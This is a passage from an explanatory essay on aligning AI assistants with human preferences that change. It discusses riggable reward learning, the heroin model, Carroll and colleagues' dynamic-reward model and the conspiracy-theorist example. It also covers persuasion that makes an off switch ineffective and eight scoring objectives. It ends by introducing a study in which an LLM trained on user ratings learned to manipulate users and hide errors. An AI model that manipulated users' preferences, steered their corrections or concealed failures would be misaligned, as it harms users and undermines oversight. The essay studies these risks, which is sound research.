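- When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. As long as it had not asked, its rule treated both careers as equally likely, so it took the money for a supposed reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while a trip to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.
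- When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but its true average was 2.45.

A standard assistance game avoids all of these problems because learning about a fixed θ by Bayes' rule is uninfluenceable. This holds only if all the rules are set beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This makes it hard for designers to keep correcting a machine while preventing it from steering their corrections.

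### A fixed θ and a wrong model of people

Even with a fixed θ, the assistant needs the right model of how behaviour reveals preferences. Stuart Armstrong gives an example of what can happen without one in a blog post, *Heroin model: AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*. An assistant can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. It gives a probability of 0.45 to a mild dislike of heroin and 0.45 to a strong dislike. Forcing heroin on someone with a mild dislike is worth −1, and on someone with a strong dislike −2. Leaving them alone is worth +1 or +2. Even if the remaining 10% stood for a strong liking, forcing would be worth at most

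0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15,

and leaving the person alone would be worth at least 1.15. The assistant leaves the person alone.

Now suppose that the assistant first learns exactly how people behave. A person who has had heroin forced on them will desperately seek more, while a person left alone will mildly avoid it. Because the assistant assumes that people always act on their preferences, it infers that the person strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on them and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. A simple liking or dislike would not fit both behaviors. Under this conditional preference, forcing heroin on the person is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the assistant forces it on them.

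The assistant has treated θ as fixed throughout and its predictions are perfect, but in this example better predictions made it behave worse. Anyone who thinks the drug overwrites what the person wanted would say the assistant has manipulated that person. A correct model would treat the craving as an effect of the injection, not as evidence of what the person wanted before. More observation can't lead the assistant to that model, because any behaviour can be explained as rational if the assumed preference is complicated enough.

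A reader of *Heroin model* objected that the person never chooses between being forced and being left alone, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. If everything that followed an injection were worth 10 less, the addict would behave exactly the same, but forcing would be worth −8 and the assistant would refrain. Armstrong agreed that such comparisons need some common scale. The assistant's actions therefore depend on assumptions it had before it saw any behaviour. The example shows that a fixed θ is compatible with manipulation, but an assistant with different starting assumptions might leave the person alone.

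### A model in which θ changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption of a fixed θ altogether. Russell is one of the authors. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S and Θ are again the possible states of the world and the possible values of θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant. The person is part of the assistant's surroundings and makes no moves.
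- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′, given the present state, the present θ and the assistant's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value of a step from s to s′, as a person with preferences θ would judge it.

The important change is that the rule T here determines the next θ as well as the next state of the world, so an action can change the person. In the 2016 definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, T determines only the next state. The same event can also have several values, because R_θ may assign it a different value for each θ.

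θ covers more than preferences in the everyday sense. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state and include anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as beliefs and moods. They doubt that a passing appetite or a corrected false belief should count as a change in what someone wants. But current methods of learning from people don't separate these things from lasting preferences, so a change in any of them can look like a change in the reward function.

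In a dynamic-reward model, a policy may be best under one θ and poor under another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ that the person could come to have. In such a problem, the instruction "do what the person wants" doesn't fully specify which policy the machine should choose.

One definition of influence compares an assistant's policy with doing nothing. Under this inaction baseline, the person's preferences would still develop, perhaps partly by chance. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the ways their preferences could develop. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person. If even one of the best policies doesn't influence the person, the objective creates no such incentive.

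The definition covers both welcome and unwelcome changes, and it identifies whether preferences changed but not by how much. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures the size of a change as a distance between the preferences expected under the assistant's policy and those expected under a reference policy. It notes that a suitable reference policy depends on the person's culture and stage of development. For example, a tutor doing nothing would be an odd reference for how a child would naturally have developed.

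### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob judges each action as follows:

| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

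Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to enjoy them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he lost interest. The best policy for one is the worst for the other, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One apparently fair solution is to let Bob judge each step by the preferences he has at that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use something close to it, because they usually count engagement such as clicks, and people click according to what they want at the time.

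Bob starts in his natural state. If the assistant does nothing, it earns 10 at every step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 at the first step, when natural Bob is still the judge. From then on, influenced Bob is the judge, and the assistant earns 100 at each step. Over H steps, doing nothing is worth 10H, and influencing Bob is worth −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Steps (H) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
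|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over two steps, influencing Bob scores lower than leaving him alone, but over any longer horizon the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way. Judged by Bob's natural preferences, this policy would be worth −300 over three steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of problems, in which the person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the assistant can earn a higher average reward per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough, because the gains from later steps eventually outweigh the one-time early loss.

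This assistant knows both of Bob's reward functions and exactly how its actions affect him. Carroll and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and they argue that it strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even when there is nothing left to learn about Bob. Adding uncertainty wouldn't solve it. Suppose the assistant didn't know whether influenced Bob would value conspiracy theories at 50 or at 150. If both were equally likely, it would use the average of 100 and make the same choice. Asking Bob first wouldn't change the choice either, because his objection would only confirm the loss of 100 at the first step, which the assistant has already taken into account.

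### The off switch after persuasion

Changeable preferences can also make the off switch ineffective even if no one disables it. The following illustration, which is not from a published paper, adds one move to the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It uses the plan equally likely to be worth −4, 1 or 6 to the person. If the assistant waits and lets a rational person decide, the result is worth 2.33 on average.

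Now suppose that the assistant can first talk to the person about the plan, and that doing so raises U by 5. The possible values become 1, 6 and 11. The person is still rational and still has a working off switch, but now says yes in every case. The result is worth (1 + 6 + 11)/3 = 6 on average by the person's new preferences, but only 1 by the old ones. That is less than the 2.33 from honest waiting and the same as if the assistant had never asked.

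| Increase in U | Values after the conversation | Does the person stop the worst plan? | Result by the new preferences | Result by the old preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4, 1, 6 | Yes | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | −2, 3, 8 | Yes | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 1, 6, 11 | No | 6.00 | 1.00 |

A smaller increase of 2 changes no decision, because the person still refuses the worst plan, but it raises the assistant's score, measured by the new preferences, from 2.33 to 3.67. So an assistant that uses those preferences has a reason to persuade the person even when the change is too small to affect what the person decides. It would accept a loss of up to 3.67 elsewhere for the chance to raise U by 5.

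The original theorem still holds after the conversation. The assistant doesn't know which of the three values is true, and no other option is better than waiting. It has no reason to interfere with the off switch, because it knows the person won't use it. The theorem compares waiting, acting and shutting down for a given U, but doesn't cover a move that changes U beforehand.

The failure lies partly in the target. The assistant's task was to do what the person wants, and it raised its score by changing what the person wants. As in Bob's case, the gain appears only if the assistant judges the result by the new preferences. If it kept using the old ones, the result would fall from 2.33 to 1, so it would leave the person's opinion of the plan alone.

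The person's answer is also no longer independent evidence. Before the conversation, a "yes" rules out −4 and raises the assistant's estimate of U from 1 to 3.5. After the conversation, the person would say yes in all three cases, so the answer gives no information about the old preferences and the estimate should stay at 1. An assistant that overlooked its own effect on the person would raise the estimate to 3.5 and conclude that the person had approved a good plan.

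These failures can occur separately. Influenced Bob accurately reports what he likes, so his behaviour is good evidence of his preferences, but those preferences have changed. Someone who says yes under pressure may still want what they wanted before, although their answer no longer shows it. A better model of behaviour helps with pressure, because an assistant that knows it caused the "yes" can disregard it. It doesn't help with Bob, because his answers are already accurate.

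### When preferences react to what happens

Efficient learning also becomes harder to guarantee when preferences can change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a 63% guarantee in July 2026, but it holds only for preferences fixed before play. Their paper also shows what can happen if preferences react to earlier rounds.

The proof uses a guessing game. In each round, the person has one of three preferences and can send one of two signals. The assistant sees the signal and names a preference, and both players receive 1 if the assistant is correct and 0 otherwise. An adversary chooses the person's preference for each round. It knows the players' strategies and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not the outcomes of any random choices in the current round.

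To identify each of the three preferences more than half the time, the players would need a separate signal for each that the assistant interprets correctly more than half the time. They have only two signals, so at least one preference is identified at most half the time, and the adversary picks it. Over T rounds, the players can expect at most T/2.

A fixed pair of policies would have done better in hindsight. The rarest of the three preferences came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a pair that ignored it and used one signal for each of the others would have earned at least 2T/3. The shortfall is therefore at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6, or 100 points after 600 rounds. It grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the players never learn to eliminate it. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the shortfall is at least (N − 2)/(2N) × T, which approaches half a point per round as N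 grows.

This bound compares the players with the best pair's full reward, while the positive result guarantees only 63% of it. With three preferences, the two results are compatible, because 63% of 2/3 is about 0.42, which is below the bound of one half. With five preferences and four signals, the best pair earns at least 4/5 per round, and 63% of that is slightly more than one half. By the same argument, the adversary can then prevent the players from reaching even 63% of the best pair's reward.

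The proof assumes an adversary that picks preferences to make the players fail, whereas an assistant that could influence preferences would pick ones that make the task easy. In the guessing game, it would get the person to want the same thing in every round, name that thing each time and earn a perfect score. The bound shows that a learning guarantee for preferences fixed in advance does not carry over to preferences that change in response to play. It does not estimate how much harm an influencing assistant would do.

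### Could θ simply be part of the state?

A mathematician might object that changing preferences don't require a new model. Assistance games already allow the state of the world to change, so designers could include the person's current preferences in the state and use a single reward function that depends on them. For example, one reward function that takes hunger into account can cover someone who is hungry in one state and full in the next.

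The reply is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a way to score whole histories of events and preferences, an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward function has the same best policies. They construct this problem by recording the entire history in the state and giving the whole score as reward at the end. For real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

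However, the construction starts from a chosen score, and that choice distinguishes the two Bobs. With θ in the state, the most direct approach is to score each step by the current θ. This is real-time reward again, and it leads the assistant to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is three steps or more, because the assistant can raise its reward by changing Bob's preferences like any other feature of the world. The same scoring would reward an assistant in the office-supplies game for persuading the person to want only paperclips.

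Designers could choose a different score, but including θ in the state doesn't determine which one. Carroll and colleagues prefer their own notation because it keeps the competing judgements visible. Natural Bob objects to conspiracy theories even in a future where he would enjoy them. The dynamic-reward model represents this objection as the value that natural Bob's reward function assigns to a step experienced by influenced Bob. A reward function that evaluates each step using only the current θ omits that value.

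A more ambitious version of the reply keeps θ fixed but has it describe what a person wants over a whole life, including which changes in their own preferences they would accept. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera but object to anyone drawing them into a conspiracy theory. Since this larger θ would never change, an assistant that learned about it correctly could not steer its own belief about θ, and the standard model's protection would return.

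Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a θ can be learned, or even that everyone has one. To infer it from ordinary behaviour, a learning method would need a correct account of every human bias and of how preferences change over time. Otherwise, people would have to be fully informed, impartial and calm when they gave feedback, an ideal that nobody attains. The assistant would also have to learn θ from behaviour that it can influence. In Armstrong's example, the assistant already used a fixed preference that covered both the forced and the unforced case, but it mistook the addict's craving for evidence of what the person had wanted all along.

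The formal structure of a problem may not be enough to expose this kind of mistake. Another reader of *Heroin model* suggested replacing the heroin with a sock, so that the assistant gives someone a sock and the person then looks for another. The states, actions and numbers can stay the same, but few people would object to the gift. An assistant that sees only the states and numbers would have to treat the two cases alike, unless its designers had specified which changes in a person are acceptable and which version of the person should judge them.

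## Which of a person's preferences should count when they change?

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that it can be unclear which instruction an assistant should follow. In their harder version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. It talks her out of her resolution, and she ends up content, although her earlier self would have been horrified. An assistant needs some way to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

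### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences can change. Each objective scores the assistant's actions by the preferences of some version of the person, but they differ in which version they use. One of them is real-time scoring, under which the assistant turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | The thought behind it | A case that breaks it |
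|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The person's at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Bob again, after a single step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | An assistant gains nothing from changes that its score ignores | A would-be poet ends up in a life he dislikes |
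| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | People should be free to develop as they would have without the assistant | The same poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the assistant may not alter how preferences develop | A ban on influence makes real-time scoring safe | A tutor or therapist may not help anyone change |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | An assistant that ignores the future can't profit from changing it | Clickbait |
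| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Some preferences are the right ones | The poet, if the designers choose his ambition |
| Improvement for every self | All those the person could come to have | Nobody should lose by the assistant's existence | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final scoring judges every step by the preferences a person has at the end, after any manipulation has happened. If the assistant shows Bob conspiracy theories once, he later values that step at 100, compared with at most 10 for doing nothing. Under real-time scoring, influencing him is worthwhile only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to final scoring, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have influenced them.

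Myopic scoring counts only the immediate step, so a system gains nothing from influence that would raise its score later. Some kinds of influence still raise the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now but makes readers trust the recommendations less afterwards, and a one-step score leaves out that loss.

Privileged scoring works well if the designers choose the right set of preferences. They might choose the preferences a person would have if fully informed, for example. But to choose the right set for every situation, they would have to solve the original problem of which preferences should count.

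### The poet who will hate poetry

Initial scoring looks like the safest of these objectives, because an assistant whose score ignores new preferences seems to have no reason to create them. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with a case adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

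In their example, each step of life as a poet is worth −10 to the Derek who dislikes it. Suppose that it is worth +10 to the ambitious Derek and that both put his present life at 0. The assistant gets him writing at once, and he changes his mind after the first step. Over ten steps, the initial score is 10 × 10 = 100, and the real-time score is 10 − 9 × 10 = −80. Leaving him alone scores 0 either way, so an assistant with the initial objective makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him. It would do the same if each step were worth −1,000 to the Derek who dislikes it, because the initial score doesn't include that value.

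The assistant has changed Derek's preferences as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, even though its score doesn't take the change into account.

Natural-shift scoring fails here too. Derek would keep his ambition if the assistant did nothing, so his ambitious self judges every step. Final scoring leads to an even stranger best policy, in which the assistant encourages Derek at every step except the last, then stops so that he is ambitious again when he looks back.

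### Locking preferences in

Serving initial preferences can also prevent changes that ought to happen. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants. Under initial scoring, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step and scores 100 each time. If he loses interest one day, the assistant still scores 100 for drawing him back in, and his new objection does not lower the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They expect a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences once and then serves them for a long time. If the client endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would encourage them, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

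An assistant can also lock preferences in by keeping people away from new experiences. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot cook soup together in a computer game. At first the person cares only about the team's score and delivering finished soups. Doing a task makes the person enjoy it more, so after adding a single onion to a pot, they would like adding onions as much as delivering soups. They would then spend less time on deliveries, which their initial preferences reward. The robot therefore has a reason to stand between the person and the onions, even when adding one would raise the score.

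Asking people again from time to time what they want may not help, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the assistant that he wants to stay one.

### What if the assistant had done nothing?

Natural-shift scoring, constrained scoring and the every-self objective all depend on the inaction baseline. Natural-shift scoring averages over the preferences the person might have had if left alone. If Alice, left alone, had a 30% chance of losing interest in her health by next month, that month's score would give 70% weight to the preferences of her health-conscious self and 30% to those of her indifferent self.

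Inaction is often hard to define, since a recommender system, for example, has to show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a system based on upvotes to do so by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but still find the baseline useful for theoretical analysis. They think designers should be especially careful about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

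Even a perfect definition would leave a second difficulty, because the way people's preferences develop without AI is not always good for them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, in which people unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised the same concern about people who live under deprivation or oppression. A woman who has never had a chance to study may sincerely say that she has no wish to. Under constrained scoring, an assistant would break its rule if it revived that wish, but not if it left her resigned.

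The constraint also rules out influence that people seek out. Students go to tutors, and patients to therapists, partly to change. In Bob's case, Derek's case and most of the paper's other examples, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies constrained scoring.

### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and will object.

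Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematics for this case as for Bob's. Tired Diana's numbers match natural Bob's, and energised Diana's match influenced Bob's. Yet many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch.

The table shows the best policy under each objective over at least three steps, when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts ambitious and Diana starts tired. It leaves out privileged scoring, where the best policy depends on which self the designers choose.

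| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage until the last step | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
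| Improvement for every self | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row of the table, as the heroin and sock cases would. If the right answers for two such cases differ, any objective that uses only the numbers and the rules for how preferences change gets at least one of them wrong.

The "if" matters because the verdict on Diana is open to dispute. She may have good reasons for wanting a quiet evening, and overruling her would be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving her alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

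One could also reply that the model is incomplete, and that a fuller description would include whatever makes the two cases different. They accept that their argument depends partly on this, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from people as rewards. Some of it would be easy to record, though. Diana may have signed up for the trainer knowing what it does, while Bob may have had no idea that anyone was trying to convert him. A list of rewards for each self leaves out such facts about how the change happened.

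### Changes that every self accepts

The last of the eight objectives is the authors' own proposal. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π when preferences θ score every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could come to have.

Among these policies, the assistant chooses one that it could not improve for any θ without making it worse for another.

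The objective permits some influence on preferences. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up. But Taylor would rank staying stuck last under any of these possible preferences, so the assistant may encourage either career.

A similar idea appears in the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test. Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have produced that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say their condition generalises Pettigrew's to long series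 of actions.

Giving every possible self a veto makes the assistant extremely cautious. For Bob, Derek and Diana, at least one possible self objects to any intervention, so the assistant does nothing. The rule also gives a veto to selves that few people would want to protect. A committed conspiracy theorist could block any attempt to talk him out of his beliefs, even if he might be glad of it afterwards. The authors suggest that if inaction is the only policy that qualifies, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

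### Weighing one self against another

An advantage of unanimity is that nobody has to compare one self's gain with another's loss. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that people facing decisions about their own lives should make such comparisons, by giving a weight to each of their past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the highest weighted average.

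For Bob, this means finding a weight w for his natural self and giving his influenced self 1 − w. A step of conspiracy theories is then worth −100w + 100(1 − w), and a step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w). Inaction wins if w is above 200/310, or about 65%. The threshold for Diana's tired self is also 65%. Someone who wants different outcomes for the two must therefore have a reason other than these numbers to give tired Diana less weight than natural Bob.

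Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's theory as real progress but raise several difficulties. If people choose new weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. Natural Bob's opinion of a future as a happy conspiracy theorist may already include how much he cares about that future self, in which case the weights count that concern twice. And Pettigrew is concerned with people deciding for themselves, so the theory puts less emphasis on whether someone else brought about the new self.

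Weighted averages and real-time scoring also need a common scale across selves. Suppose a person's first self values inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0, while a second self values them at 25 and 20. The intervention produces the second self, and inaction restores the first. Over ten steps, constant inaction has a real-time score of 50, while intervening nine times and doing nothing at the last step scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. An assistant maximizing this score would intervene even though both selves prefer inaction, because the second self rates both options higher.

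Bob's selves could even compete by assigning more extreme numbers. Natural Bob might value becoming a conspiracy theorist at −10,000, to make sure that it is never worthwhile. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own figures, and the model sets no limit on how far either could go.

Parfit's book contains two older answers. According to the present-aim theory, it is rational for people to act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. This theory is close to initial scoring. According to the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. Carroll and colleagues find no clear equivalent among their objectives, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify who decides what is best. In an earlier paper, Parfit considered evaluating a life as a whole, from no particular moment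 in it. He rejected this as a practical possibility because people always evaluate at some point in time.

Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on the whole calculation. Some experiences, such as having a first child, change what people care about in ways they can't fully understand beforehand. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for such a choice, because they can't know how the options will seem to the person they become. Pettigrew's weighted average is partly a response to this argument, and it did not persuade Paul. The assistants in the examples above know what every possible self values, but a real assistant would have to estimate those values before the person has them.

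### Judging the process instead of the result

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that machines could learn people's preferences about the processes that change their preferences, rather than about the changes themselves. He points out that a person who wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake, but lacks the ability to act on that preference. The processes include travelling widely, joining a community that debates many moral traditions, and spending time alone in reflection. People enter them without expecting to arrive at any particular view, but they expect the resulting preferences to be better.

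This distinction helps with Diana. If she already wants to exercise but is too tired to start, a nudge helps her do what she wants. Bob has no such wish for conspiracy theories. The dynamic-reward model can't express this difference directly, because its reward functions score events in the world, not changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can explicitly state preferences about those changes.

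Nora Ammann has developed the most systematic version of the idea. The core claim of Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem* has two halves. AI systems must not cause changes of value illegitimately, and they must not prevent legitimate ones. Ammann argues for this from three premises, also set out in the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*:

1. Human values are malleable.
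2. Some changes of value are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and are becoming better at it.

The second half of the claim rules out initial scoring as a general solution, because an assistant that kept Charlie in his unhealthy patterns of thought would prevent a legitimate change.

Ammann distinguishes the two kinds of change by how far people determine the change themselves. If the assistant quietly soothes Alice's worries because satisfied users raise its score, the change is mostly the assistant's doing and fails this test. The test is less useful in the original version, where Alice made the resolution and later dropped it. Both decisions were her own, and the first was meant to constrain the second. Preferences about processes can change too. Someone who has come to trust a manipulative source may sincerely approve of the way it changed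 them. So a theory of legitimate change needs some standard that doesn't depend entirely on what the changed person thinks.

### Serving a role instead of a self

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant that helps someone with everything over a long period. It does not object to learning a reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort. Micah Carroll is an author of both papers.

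One proposal is to serve people's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew more or thought harder. This works when someone changes their mind because they have learned something. But preferences also change when people drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to bad circumstances. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so we can't choose between them by asking which are better informed.

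Their alternative is to align each system with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin to sketch:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
- It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop, without manipulating or restricting them.
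- It takes other people's interests into account, and may refuse to help with harm.

They argue that developers already do something like this but call it something else. The raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which are standards for a job rather than the raters' own wishes as users. Preferences still matter as information, since the assistant has to know what each user likes.

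A role-based approach has a practical advantage over the eight objectives, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on which self is the true one. Derek's assistant could tell him that he would probably come to dislike a poet's life, offer to help if he still wants to try, and leave the decision to him, without anyone having to settle how much his disappointed later self counts.

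Under the third item on the list, a good assistant lets values change through what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "normatively acceptable" forms of exploration, reflection, choice or drift. This raises the original question again, because their proposal needs either a theory like Ammann's or an agreement to specify which forms are acceptable. They prefer an agreement negotiated among everyone the system affects.

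### When society changes as well

Any agreed standards will themselves go out of date. In July 2026, three Google DeepMind researchers published a mathematical model of what happens when personal assistants serve people's past values while social norms move on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as a point V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values best suited to current social conditions as E. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant, the points move as follows:

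- rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its record of the person's values at rate λ. The authors call α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards the recorded values.

If E drifts at a steady speed, the person ends up following at a constant distance, equal to (α + λ)/(λw) times the drift per step. With their default value of w = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

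| Pull of the assistant (α) | Updating rate of the assistant (λ) | Person's lag behind society | Assistant's lag behind the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 36 steps | 2 steps |

A stronger pull leaves people further behind, but faster updating makes up for much of this. The last column shows that the distance between assistant and person is 1/λ steps, whatever the pull. This explains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which people keep using the assistant because it seems to know them as well as ever, while both fall behind. In a simulation with a sudden large shift in norms, people whose assistants pulled strongly stayed far from the new norms and kept using the assistants heavily, while those whose assistants pulled weakly soon recovered.

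The effect grows if society also learns from its members. If institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people adjust to institutions, social change proceeds at half the speed that outside causes such as new technology would produce, even without any pull from assistants. The speed falls to a third when α and λ are both 0.1, and to a sixth when α is raised to 0.4. The authors call this double stagnation.

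They connect the result to Pettigrew, because an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. They propose weakening the pull and speeding up the updating whenever a person's values are far from E.

This is lock-in on the scale of a society, but the study doesn't show that people ought to keep up with social change. It contains no data from people, and its main result follows closely from the assumptions that people do best when their values match E and that the assistant can only pull them towards the past. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also move in a harmful direction, for example when protections for human rights erode, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. Their remedy would weaken that attachment when it was needed. To avoid this, the assistant would have to know which social changes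 are good, but in the model all of them are.

### Acceptable help without a theory

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive account of what is best for a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without one. Parents, teachers and friends routinely help others whose preferences are changing, mostly in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable. Societies also hold elections, although theorists have proved that no voting method has every desirable property. AI systems might make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

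The comparison with human helpers has limits. A friend influences a few people, who know the friend well and can argue back, whereas one AI model may talk with hundreds of millions. A friend also rarely works for a company that profits when those people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' interests. "Acceptable" is also hard to turn into a training objective, because developers need a score, and every score in the first table failed in at least one case.

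This position does allow a modest policy in Alice's case. When she asks for fast food, her assistant could remind her of her earlier request and check that she has changed her mind. If she has, it could place the order without trying to persuade her either way. Most people would probably accept that, even though it breaks the promise she asked the assistant to keep.

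## Do AI systems in fact change what people want?

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented examples, but researchers have tested how real chatbots influence people, with tens of thousands of participants. One conversation can shift political opinions and moral judgements for weeks, and a month of daily use can make people more willing to confide in a chatbot. Nobody yet knows whether years of use change what people fundamentally care about.

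### Belief, attitude, choice and preference

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the filters at a nearby factory have failed. Four things may change:

- a belief: the person now thinks that the factory is polluting the river;
- a stated attitude: in a survey, they agree that the factory should close;
- a choice: they sign a petition against it;
- a lasting preference: a year later, they give clean rivers more weight against jobs than they used to, in other disputes as well as this one.

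Each of these changes can happen without the next. Someone who has always cared about clean rivers may sign the petition because of the news. An assistance game with a fixed θ can handle that case, because the facts have changed but the person's preferences haven't. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model would count all four changes as influence, since its θ includes beliefs and moods. But deciding which self should count is hardest for the fourth change.

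The danger that the dynamic-reward model describes requires both an incentive to influence people and an actual effect on them. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot can shift someone's opinion even though its training never rewarded that, and training can reward a kind of influence that real people would resist.

### Training on users' approval

The best-known experiment on the incentive dates from 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. There were four settings:

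- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that supported them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
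- In political chats, users liked agreement.

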